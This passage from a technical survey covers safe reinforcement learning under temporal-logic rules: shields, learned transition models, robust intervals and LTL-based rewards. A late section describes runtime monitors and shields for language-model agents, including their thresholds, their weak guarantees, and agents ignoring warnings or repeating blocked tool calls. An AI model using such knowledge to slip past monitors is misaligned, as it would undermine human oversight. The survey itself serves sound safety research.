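Both calculations rely on a "violated" state. A rule such as "always eventually charge" has none, so full LTL needs a different target. The standard solution uses end components. An end component is a set of product states, with one or more actions chosen in each. An agent that takes only these actions never leaves the set and can reach every state in it from every other. In a finite MDP, an infinite run eventually stays in one end component with probability 1.

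Suppose the robot could return safely from the detour to the start, and the detour had a charger. The start and the detour, with the actions "long" and "return", would then form an end component, so the robot could keep charging forever. It could not do this if the charger were at the edge instead, because "back" leads into the restricted area one time in twenty, so the start and the edge do not form an end component. The robot would eventually slip, and the probability of satisfying "always eventually charge" would be 0, even if a slip happened only once in a million trips.

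A program first finds the end components in which the agent can satisfy the rule, for example by passing through a marked state of a Büchi automaton infinitely often. This step requires only the graph. The program then uses the transition probabilities to compute the highest probability of reaching one of these components, by value iteration with a maximum in place of the minimum.

A shield that uses these results can keep the robot from losing its last chance to charge, but making it charge is harder. Könighofer and colleagues note that preventing dead ends is enough if the agent keeps exploring every permitted action. Otherwise, the shield must eventually force an action, and no matter when it does, the agent might have charged on its own a little later.

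### The first experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports experiments in four settings. Two were grid worlds where a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the other had bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shields for these grids took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. In the grid with bombs, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the top score.

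A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Its shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall closer than 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

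These results show what a shield can do with excellent information. The shields for the grid worlds used a precise model, and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the simulator while the agent saw only the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but consider it unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

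Jansen and colleagues tested their probabilistic shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots while ghosts give chase. They first learned how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then turned this behaviour into transition probabilities. The shield considered the next 10 steps. Over 300 training games, the averages were as follows:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
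|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved every score, but in the largest maze the ghosts still caught the player in almost every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts. A low risk over the next ten steps is therefore weak evidence that the player will survive a game lasting hundreds of steps.

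In their second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other vehicles. They shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. The forklift completed 16% of its runs with no shielded crossings, 31% with two, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect.

### What current shields assume

The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues makes the same distinction. Shields with absolute guarantees require knowledge of every possible transition, while shields with probabilistic guarantees require the transition probabilities, or at least enough information to compute an upper bound on the risk. The review's main constructions also assume finitely many states, discrete time steps and exact information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues mention extensions to continuous systems and to several agents, and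 stress that every guarantee holds only relative to the model.

In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings, with a 5% chance that wind would push it off course. They compared risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. But the drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone and the one with a threshold of 0, which learned to fly all the way around a building.

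Some recent work goes beyond a single threshold. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a paper for the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR), build shields for CPCTL, a probabilistic branching-time logic. An LTL formula describes one run, while a branching-time formula can also describe the futures that are open at each point of a run. Their experiments use this constraint:

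P≥q (G P≥0.6 (G ¬unsafe))

It requires that, with probability at least q, the agent always remains in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. They suggest interpreting the other states as situations where a human should take over.

Their method assigns each state a promise, which is the probability of compliance that the agent must still achieve from there. At each step, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and a new promise for each possible next state. The shield accepts this choice only if some policy can achieve each new promise and the average of the new promises, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at least as high as the current promise. If the agent's neural network proposes a choice that fails, the program mixes it with a safe one until it passes.

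This solves the shuttling problem. Suppose the robot must stay out of the restricted area with probability 0.95. If it chooses "short" with certainty, the promise at the edge is also 0.95. "Forward" achieves only 0.9, so the robot must turn back. Turning back loses 5%, so the promise at the start must then be 1, which only "long" can meet. The robot can therefore make one trip to the edge instead of ten. A coin toss between the two routes is also permitted, since ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1 = 0.95.

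Heck and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because the agent has to declare how it will divide the permitted risk. In the two-room puzzle, it would have to commit in advance to the room where it may choose the fatal action.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli prove that their agents satisfy the constraint throughout training and can still reach the highest reward available under it. Both results assume that the full transition function is known. The program takes the MDP as input and uses P(s′ | s, a) in both the advance calculation and the check at each step, so the transition graph alone would not be enough. They tested the method on a video-streaming task and three games, including a Pac-Man maze with over 100,000 states, using a single laptop-class processor. The experiments plot reward for q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 but include no competing method, so they show that the approach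 is feasible but not whether it earns more reward than others.

### Too many states

The usual objection to all these methods is that there are too many states. In Pac-Man, each dot is either present or eaten, so every additional dot doubles the number of states. Jansen and colleagues estimate about 10⁵⁰ states for the full version of one maze.

Most of this detail has no bearing on safety. Without the dots, the same maze has about 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues reduce the work further by treating each position separately and ignoring ghosts that cannot reach the player within the horizon. They also compute the risk from each ghost on its own and combine the results, which can understate the danger. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the best escape from one leads to the other, but calculating the risk from each ghost separately would show a way out in both cases.

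Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. A shield is therefore most likely to be practical where only a small part of the environment determines whether the agent is safe.

### A wrong model

A missing arrow in the transition graph is more serious, because the shield can steer the agent into danger. Suppose the floor plan leaves out an open door on the detour, through which the robot sometimes rolls into the restricted area. The shield still blocks "short" and so sends the robot past the door on every trip. In the design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the game counts as won from then on, and the protection can end altogether.

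An extra transition in the model does less harm than a missing one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a shield for a rule of the form "never enter these states" remains valid if the model contains every real transition, even if it also contains some that never happen. The extra transitions can only make the shield more cautious. This does not hold if the agent must also reach a goal, because the model's only route to the goal might use a transition that never happens, and the shield would then let the agent into a real dead end. For such rules, the paper's guarantee requires the model to contain exactly the real transitions.

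A cautious designer can therefore add arrows wherever there is doubt, although with enough of them the shield will block nearly everything.

Shields with a threshold also depend on the transition probabilities. If someone waxes the floor and both slip probabilities at the edge double, the lowest risk after "short" rises from 0.05 to 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.06 that uses the old probabilities still permits "short". The game would not be affected, since it does not use the probabilities.

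One option is to compute the shield for a range of transition functions. If the chance of slipping on the way back is between 0.03 and 0.08, and going forward is riskier, the shield uses 0.08 and blocks "short". Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their robust shields permit exactly the policies that are safe for every transition function in a set. The guarantee therefore applies only if the real transition function is in that set. If the graph of possible transitions is known but their probabilities are not, a program can estimate the probabilities during training, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

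### No safe action left

In the game, an agent always has a permitted action if it starts in the winning region and the model is right. A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this. For example, an action might lead, one time in ten, to a state where even the best choice carries a risk of 0.5. The action's overall risk is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.06 permits it. But if the agent reaches that state, the shield blocks every action.

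Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for such cases, either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The relative threshold of Jansen and colleagues has the safest-action fallback built in. But the safest action may still be very dangerous, and the designer should know before deployment how often the agent will need the fallback.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) check for this problem in advance by verifying realizability, which means that the shield can produce a safe action in every state of the environment. Their check also covers rules with memory, such as a ban on driving in loops. They applied it to robot navigation and to a multi-agent simulation, both with continuous states and actions.

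### Hidden states

So far the shield has always had access to the robot's location. Suppose the edge and the detour look the same in the robot's camera. "Forward" is safe in one place and risky in the other, so a shield that relied only on the current image would have to block it in both.

Carr and colleagues solve this by keeping track of every state the agent could be in. After each action, the program collects all possible next states and discards those that do not fit the new observation. A robot that took the long route can only be on the detour, so the shield permits "forward". The shield permits an action only if the agent can still satisfy the rule from every set of states that could result. The method needs the transition graph but no probabilities, because the outcome depends only on which states are possible. Tracking sets of states makes the problem much larger, since n states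 can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets. Carr and colleagues nevertheless computed all shields for their test cases within a few minutes.

They trained agents on six grid tasks with limited visibility, such as reaching a goal while avoiding moving robots. An agent could commit at most one violation per episode. With REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, the average results over 5,000 episodes were these:

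| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Suddenly off after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradually off after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Agents can evidently learn much of the cautious behavior that a shield enforces if the shield is phased out slowly, though the results in the last row would not satisfy a rule that allows no violations. A shield also does not guide an agent toward its goal. In one of the tasks, an agent that chose at random among the permitted actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield.

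## Learning the transition function while limiting harm

A shield requires a model learned from data, but an agent that gathers this data without a shield can break the rule. For example, if nobody knows how slippery the floor is at the edge, the delivery robot can only find out by driving there.

Suppose the agent tries "forward" and "back" 20 times each. On average, three of these 40 tries end in the restricted area, so taking the measurement breaks the rule three times. The resulting estimate can also be wrong. There is a 4% chance that none of the 40 tries ends in a slip, in which case dividing slips by tries makes the edge look completely safe. A shield rates a state by its safest action, so it would put the edge's lowest risk at zero if either action had no recorded slips, and the chance of that is about 44%.

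More data would help, at a price. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,600 tries. Trying each action at the edge this many times would send the robot into the restricted area almost 700 times. Because the inequality has to hold for every possible probability, it requires more tries than necessary for rare events. A method that accounts for the rarity of slips needs only about 1,000 tries of "forward" for the same accuracy, but about 100 of those still end in a slip.

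Researchers have proposed several ways out, which differ mainly in what the designer has to know before the agent's first step.

### Exploring until every state is familiar

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, aim to learn a policy that satisfies an LTL formula with nearly the highest achievable probability. The designer needs to supply only the states, actions and labels, not the transition probabilities or even the transition graph, and the agent must always be able to observe its current state. The policy is "approximately correct" because it may fall short of the optimum by a small margin, and only "probably" so because an unlucky sample can always lead to a larger shortfall.

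The agent counts how often each action leads from one state to another. A state becomes "known" once the agent has tried all its actions often enough to estimate their probabilities precisely. The program builds a product MDP from the known states and merges all the others into one extra state, which it treats as a success. It then computes the policy most likely to succeed within T steps, which the agent follows. This policy is either close to the best possible or has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state, and every such visit brings that state closer to being known. When no unknown states remain, the program computes the final policy.

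Fu and Topcu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within 3ε of the optimum. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the horizon T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A large automaton does not in itself increase the number of samples, because its transitions are already known and the agent has to learn only the environment's. But a complicated formula can require a longer horizon, and the designer needs at least an upper estimate of T.

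In an example with eight states and two actions, the agent had to keep returning to one particular state forever. At 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, learning took 274,968 steps. The policy was already optimal at step 204,468, but the agent needed another 70,500 steps of data to confirm this. A margin of 0.05 reduced the total to 55,321 steps. The resulting policy was only 0.00445 below the optimum, so the guarantee was much more conservative than necessary.

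None of this protects the environment during learning. The program treats unknown states as successes, so it sends the agent to the places the agent knows least about, including dangerous ones. The delivery robot would keep driving to the edge until it had measured both actions. The algorithm also sometimes restarts the agent in a random state, which is easy in a simulator but awkward with a physical robot. These drawbacks are minor if the rule matters only after training and a good simulator is available.

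### Starting with partial knowledge

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) model exploration on how a trainee helicopter pilot learns, by lifting off slightly, landing, and hovering a little longer each time. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and can recognise danger in its immediate surroundings. It uses both to predict which actions are unsafe and explores only among the rest, a region they call the safe padding. This region grows as observations make the predictions more reliable. The LTL formula describes the agent's task, and an automaton translates it into rewards. The padding handles safety during training separately.

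The delivery robot could apply this idea by measuring how much it slips in the middle of an open hall, where slipping does no harm, before it drives along the edge. The measurement is useful only if the floor along the edge is like the floor in the hall, and the robot cannot check this from the hall.

The theoretical results show that, in the long run, learning converges and the final policy completes the task with the highest achievable probability. In the first steps, however, the padding is only as good as the agent's initial knowledge. Still, Hasanbeig and colleagues need less knowledge than the early shields did, because their agent can avoid danger before it has observed the whole MDP.

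In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) want the agent to satisfy a rule with a deadline in every episode, including the first, with at least a probability that the designer chooses. This stronger guarantee for early episodes requires a more specific assumption, that the designer knows which next states are possible after each action and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, if a move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.9, it is enough to know from past data that it does so at least 70% of the time, with ε = 0.3.

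In the paper's main example, a drone must complete a pick-up and delivery in each episode and earns rewards by flying over areas worth monitoring. It learns a value for every combination of position, automaton state and time, because the right action depends on how much time is left. Before each step, the program calculates a lower bound on the probability of completing the delivery from the next state. As long as the bound stays above the required probability, the drone may explore or collect rewards. Otherwise, it takes the action that brings it closest to completion.

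Suppose every move succeeds at least 70% of the time, and the drone is three moves from completing its task with three steps left. Its guaranteed probability of finishing in time is then only 0.7³, or about 34%. If the required probability is 90%, the drone must turn back earlier, while it still has time to repeat failed moves.

The guarantee uses the lower bound even when the true probability is higher. If we know only that "forward" at the edge takes the delivery robot to the goal at least 80% of the time, a required probability of 0.85 rules out the short route, although the true probability is 0.9. But Aksaray and colleagues show that rough bounds on a few probabilities, which are much easier to obtain than the full transition function, are enough for a guarantee that holds before the agent has learned anything.

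### Intervals instead of single numbers

An estimate of the transition function is less dangerous if the program also accounts for the estimate's uncertainty. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present robust shields that accept a set of transition functions instead of a single one. They compute this set from samples using Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a probability estimated by counting.

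After 20 tries of "back" without a slip, the 95% interval for the slip probability runs from 0 to about 17%. A robust shield uses the upper end, so it does not treat the edge as safe. If the risk limit is 6%, the shield would block the short route until the upper end fell below that. Since the real probability is 5%, this would take more than 2,000 tries, about 100 of which would end in the restricted area. If the robot learns only from real experience, that would be hard to justify for a slightly better route.

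Each interval has a small chance of missing the true probability. To be 95% sure that none of them does, the program divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the uncertain transitions, which widens every interval. The robot has four such transitions, two for each action at the edge, so the interval's upper end after 20 harmless tries is 22% instead of 17%. The robust shield's guarantee applies whenever all the intervals contain the true probabilities, so it holds with 95% confidence.

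If the transition graph is also unknown, counting alone is not enough, because no number of tries without observing a transition proves that it doesn't exist. The usual solution is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, too little probability is left for an undiscovered one. In the earlier example, an open door on the detour is missing from the floor plan. If we can assume that the robot rolls through any such door at least 1% of the time, 368 trips without an incident are enough to rule one out with the usual confidence. But someone has to justify the 1%, and the robot has to make those trips without knowing whether the door is there.

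Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. They compared these shields with a simpler one that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. At small and moderate sample sizes, the simpler shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met the requirement, and their rewards rose with the number of samples until they came close to those of a shield given the true probabilities. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not build a robust shield because no policy was safe enough under the worst case. Safety was measured over only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiment is.

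All the samples came from a simulator that can test any action in any state, so the method shows how to use data but not how to collect it safely.

### Rebuilding the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Astrid Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the shield is running. They assume that the transition graph is known, but they need neither its probabilities nor a simulator that can jump to arbitrary states. The program counts every transition the agent experiences. After every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities and computes a new shield from the worst case within them. The shield allows an action if the agent can still avoid a violation for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability after taking it. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows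 the safest one and any other whose risk is at most one percentage point higher.

At first there are no data, so a cautious shield treats almost any action that could lead to a violation as unacceptable. It cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried. For the delivery robot, the shield can approve the long route from the graph alone, but it blocks "short". The robot would then never visit the edge or learn how risky it is.

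Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. The robot has two actions at the start, so about 250 of 10,000 runs would begin on the short route, leading to perhaps 12 to 25 slips. The designer has to decide whether the information is worth those slips. When the researchers restricted random exploration to permitted actions, the agents missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

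The trade-off was clearest in an environment where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. These are the results for the final policies, averaged over 100 repetitions:

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The unshielded agent crashed in almost every episode despite a strong penalty, because the checkpoint rewards outweighed it. The agent with the adaptive shield was about as safe as the agent whose shield had the true probabilities, but it earned less than half as much reward. In most environments, the two shields also allowed about the same number of violations during training.

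In another environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the more rewarding road was dangerous. With the standard lookahead of 100 steps, the adaptive agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. Better estimates of the probabilities would not have prevented this, because the lookahead was too short.

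Other designs also learn the states of the model. Brorholt and colleagues describe an earlier method by Goodall and Belardinelli that simulates possible futures in a learned latent model, in which a neural network represents the environment in compressed form. Martin Tappler and colleagues use automata learning to build and refine a model over several rounds. These designs suit environments whose graph nobody can write down. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that shields built on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data.

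### When the estimates are wrong

Risk estimates are well calibrated if violations occur about as often as estimated. About one in a hundred of the actions that a shield rates at 1% risk should lead to a violation, provided that the agent then acts as safely as it can, as the calculation assumes. Checking this takes time, because an action with a real risk of 3% has a 5% chance of causing no violations in 100 tries.

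A designer may notice the problem sooner by counting violations that follow actions the shield has approved. The shield based on plain frequencies, for example, missed the required level of safety, probably because of estimation errors, since its construction is reliable if the probabilities are correct. Such a shield also tends to approve actions whose risk it has underestimated, because it permits the actions that look safest, and some of these look safe only because the agent has been lucky with them so far.

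When the shield underestimates an action's risk, the agent keeps taking the action, and the violations eventually correct the estimate. An overestimate remains uncorrected because the agent avoids the action. Worst-case reasoning prevents many underestimates but leads to more overestimates, which usually reduce reward and can also reduce safety.

In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, an aircraft had to keep its distance from another plane that changed altitude at random. The final policies with the adaptive shield were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agents had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the program had narrow intervals for it. Less-visited routes had wide intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agents on the familiar route even if a safer one existed. In most episodes, no action met the threshold, so the shield also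 mainly used its fallback.

Updating the shield more often did not solve the problem, and Brorholt and colleagues found no setting that was best in every environment. In the aircraft environment, the share of unsafe episodes rose to 12.9% with an update every 250 episodes and fell to 7.0% with an update every 2,000. Near the gravity well, frequent updates instead produced perfectly safe policies that received almost no reward, while rare updates produced higher rewards with 8.2% unsafe episodes.

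They also tested optimistic shields, which use the best case in each interval and allow an action until the agent's experience indicates that it is unsafe. These shields encourage exploration and keep the agent from settling on its first acceptable route, but they offer the least protection early in training, when the agent has the least data. For future work, the researchers suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter. This approach makes sense if early violations do little harm, as in a simulator, but is hard to justify for a robot near people.

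### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Researchers have recently applied similar techniques to agents in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as operating a household robot or calling software tools. Such an agent has no obvious list of states, so the designer first has to create one.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Three questions give at most eight states, and the designer removes impossible combinations. In the experiments, the answers came from the simulator's observations, so the program did not have to interpret text.

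The program then records runs of the agent and counts how often one state follows another. It adds one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that it doesn't treat a rare event as impossible. If the delivery robot's 20 tries of "forward" all went well, this method would estimate the chance of a slip at 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of zero. That is still below the true 10%.

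The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. Its probabilities combine the behaviour of the environment with that of the agent. It can therefore be used to predict that this agent is likely to reach an unsafe state, but unlike a shield, it can't be used to work out which of several actions would be safest. If someone replaces the language model or changes its instructions, the probabilities may no longer apply.

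While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt and lets it reconsider. Wang and colleagues state the rule in a branching-time logic instead of LTL, but for a requirement of the form "never unsafe" the two come to the same thing. They tested the monitor on household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024:

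| Response to risk | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at the strict threshold was better on both measures than stopping it at the lenient one. But the agent can ignore a warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

The guarantees are much weaker than the results might suggest. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but they calculate that the household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to be 95% sure that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the truth. Even that many runs would not help if the yes-or-no questions left out something important, because the calculation accounts for sampling error but not for a poor choice of states.

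Wang and colleagues also applied the monitor to the Apollo self-driving software, which does not use a language model. In one scenario, it predicted a collision 12.6 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.3 and 38.7 seconds ahead at 0.7. In runs where nothing went wrong, the monitor never raised an alarm at 0.3, but it did in 75% of runs at 0.5 and in all runs at 0.7. These alarms do not prove that the estimates were wrong, since a dangerous situation can end well. But they call their estimates well calibrated mainly because the predicted collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when a vehicle with right of way is ahead. This shows that the monitor ranks the two situations sensibly. Testing calibration would require comparing the predicted percentages with how often collisions actually occur.

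*AgentGuard* (2025) proposes learning the model while the agent runs. It converts the agent's raw inputs and outputs into events and uses them to update an MDP. A program then calculates the probability of failure from the MDP. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact finite-state machines from recorded runs of language-model agents and suggests using them for monitoring.

### Checking tool calls without learned probabilities

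For many office tasks, a learned model may be unnecessary. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, shield agents that have to follow a company's written procedures, for example when booking business trips. One rule says that the agent must check the distance before booking a train or a flight. In LTL, this is a weak "until":

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W distance checked

A program keeps a separate record for each route, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The agent's tool calls are already structured data, so the program can read them directly. A second language model translates the user's request and any free-text replies from the tools into a small set of labels. For example, if a tool describes the distance in a sentence, this model labels it as either below 500 km or 500 km or more. The rules forbid flying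 when the distance is below 500 km.

The program uses these rules to build a game against the environment, as in the strictest shields for reinforcement learning. The game covers both possible answers to whether a distance is short, so nobody needs to estimate how often it is. This works well here because the rules mostly concern the agent's own calls and their order. The program can tell before a call whether it breaks such a rule, whereas it could not tell in advance whether an agent would slip on a wet floor.

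Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same forbidden call when the shield only blocked it. Their shield therefore also suggests a permitted next step, and it does not let the agent finish while a required booking is outstanding. They measured the share of tasks in which an agent complied in all five attempts. On a set of airline tasks, the shield raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. The smallest gain across the two commercial models they tested, from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, was within the margin of error.

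A related system, *AgentLTL* (2026), also checks the order and arguments of tool calls with fixed temporal rules, both during a run and afterwards. Replacing probabilities with rules shifts the uncertainty to whether the rules are correct. Anand and colleagues used a language model to translate the company's manual into formulas, and their procedure does not guarantee a correct translation. Compliance dropped when they used weaker models for this step, and open-weight models had trouble with the labels until the researchers trained a small one for the task.

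## What can be guaranteed without knowing the transitions

LTL itself does not require a transition function, although shields need at least part of one. If the agent is allowed to learn from runs that break the rule, a model-free method such as Q-learning is enough. But for most rules, no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed number of steps without more knowledge of the environment.

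### Rewarding accepting states

Hasanbeig and colleagues turn an LTL formula into a reward by running an automaton alongside the agent. The agent receives a fixed positive reward whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, and nothing otherwise. An agent that keeps collecting this reward forever satisfies the formula.

If the discount factor is below 1, maximizing the reward does not always lead to the best policy, as Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) recall in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a robot must "always eventually charge" and can settle in one of two rooms. In the first room it can charge at every step, but it has a 50% chance of breaking down for good on the way there. The second room is safe to reach, but its charger is free only at every tenth step. The robot should choose the second room, where it satisfies the rule with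 probability 1 instead of 0.5. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.01 per charge, the expected discounted reward is 0.5 for the first room and only about 0.10 for the second, so a robot that maximizes it would choose the first.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In every other state it earns nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1, so the time between two charges costs very little. A robot that charges at every nth step then collects

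V = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹)

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the second room is worth 0.92 and the first still 0.5, so the agent chooses correctly. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching faster, the value of every policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. The agent learns these values by ordinary Q-learning on pairs of environment state and automaton state, without needing the transition probabilities or the transition graph.

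The designer still has to choose the discount factors, and the right values depend on the environment. If the charger in the second room is free only once in 1,000 steps, the room's value drops to about 0.10 and the agent goes back to the first room. Raising γ to 0.999999 would correct this. Bozkurt and colleagues show that the method works once the discount factor passes some threshold below 1. But Alur and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a large value and hope it is large enough.

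A better-designed reward would not remove this dependence. For the rule "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues prove that in some environments no reward scheme with a discount factor below 1 picks out the best policy for every possible transition function, even if the scheme can use the agent's whole history. Discounting gives the first few steps the most weight, but the rule sets no deadline for reaching the goal.

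### Neural networks and rare rewards

A table of values is impractical when positions and speeds vary continuously, so later methods use neural networks. These networks have trouble learning when rewards arrive only at accepting states, because an untrained agent may rarely reach one.

The problem gets worse if the agent also has an ordinary task reward. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region without entering a blue one. The agent also earns a reward in some small purple regions, which comes early and often, while the reward for following the rule comes only after a complete tour of the three regions. The trained agent collected the purple reward and ignored the rule.

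Shah and colleagues therefore reward partial progress. Their program lists the cycles in the automaton that lead back to an accepting state, checks after each episode which cycle the agent followed furthest, and gives a reward for each step along it. In three continuous environments, this method produced better policies than earlier ways of shaping the reward.

Shah and colleagues add the reward for the rule, multiplied by a weight λ, to the task reward. The rule is certain to take priority if λ exceeds (R_max − R_min) / (g(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest task rewards per step, γ is the discount factor for the task reward, and g is the gap in rule reward between the best policies and the next best. For task rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 1,000 for a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 for a gap of 0.001. The gap depends on the unknown transition function,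 so choosing λ poses the same problem as choosing a penalty. Shah and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune by experiment, and acknowledge that there may be no way to verify that the learned policy satisfies the rule as well as possible.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, speed up learning by replacing yes-or-no labels with soft ones that change gradually, for example as a joint approaches its speed limit. The reward then changes gradually too, so the program can calculate how a small change in the agent's action would affect it. In simulated robot control tasks, agents trained this way achieved up to twice the return of agents trained with ordinary labels. But the calculation uses derivatives of the simulator's transition function, so much of the improvement comes from information that an agent learning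 on a physical robot would not have.

Other work aims at agents that follow many rules. *DeepLTL* (2024) trains one policy that can follow new formulas without further training, including some about infinite runs, such as visiting a place again and again. *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of generalisation. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) suggests that agents may not even need access to the automaton. It reports that agents without this access do better on LTL tasks than automaton-based methods. They also learn rules that no finite automaton can track, such as doing one thing any number of times and then another the same number of times.

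These methods do not protect the agent during training. They also aim for the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula, which may be low. If every route to the goal is dangerous, the best policy still takes one of them. The designer also cannot determine from the results so far when to stop training.

### Two environments that look alike

Suppose a robot must stand guard forever and never enter a restricted area. It can stay at its first post or move once to a second post, where it will always be safe. The move has a 50% chance of taking it through the restricted area. Environments A and B differ only in the risk that the robot rolls into the restricted area while staying at the first post, which is zero in A and one in a million per step in B.

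| Policy | Probability of keeping the rule in A | Probability of keeping the rule in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 1 | 0 |
| Move | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In B, a robot that stays is certain to slip sooner or later. It should therefore stay in A and move in B.

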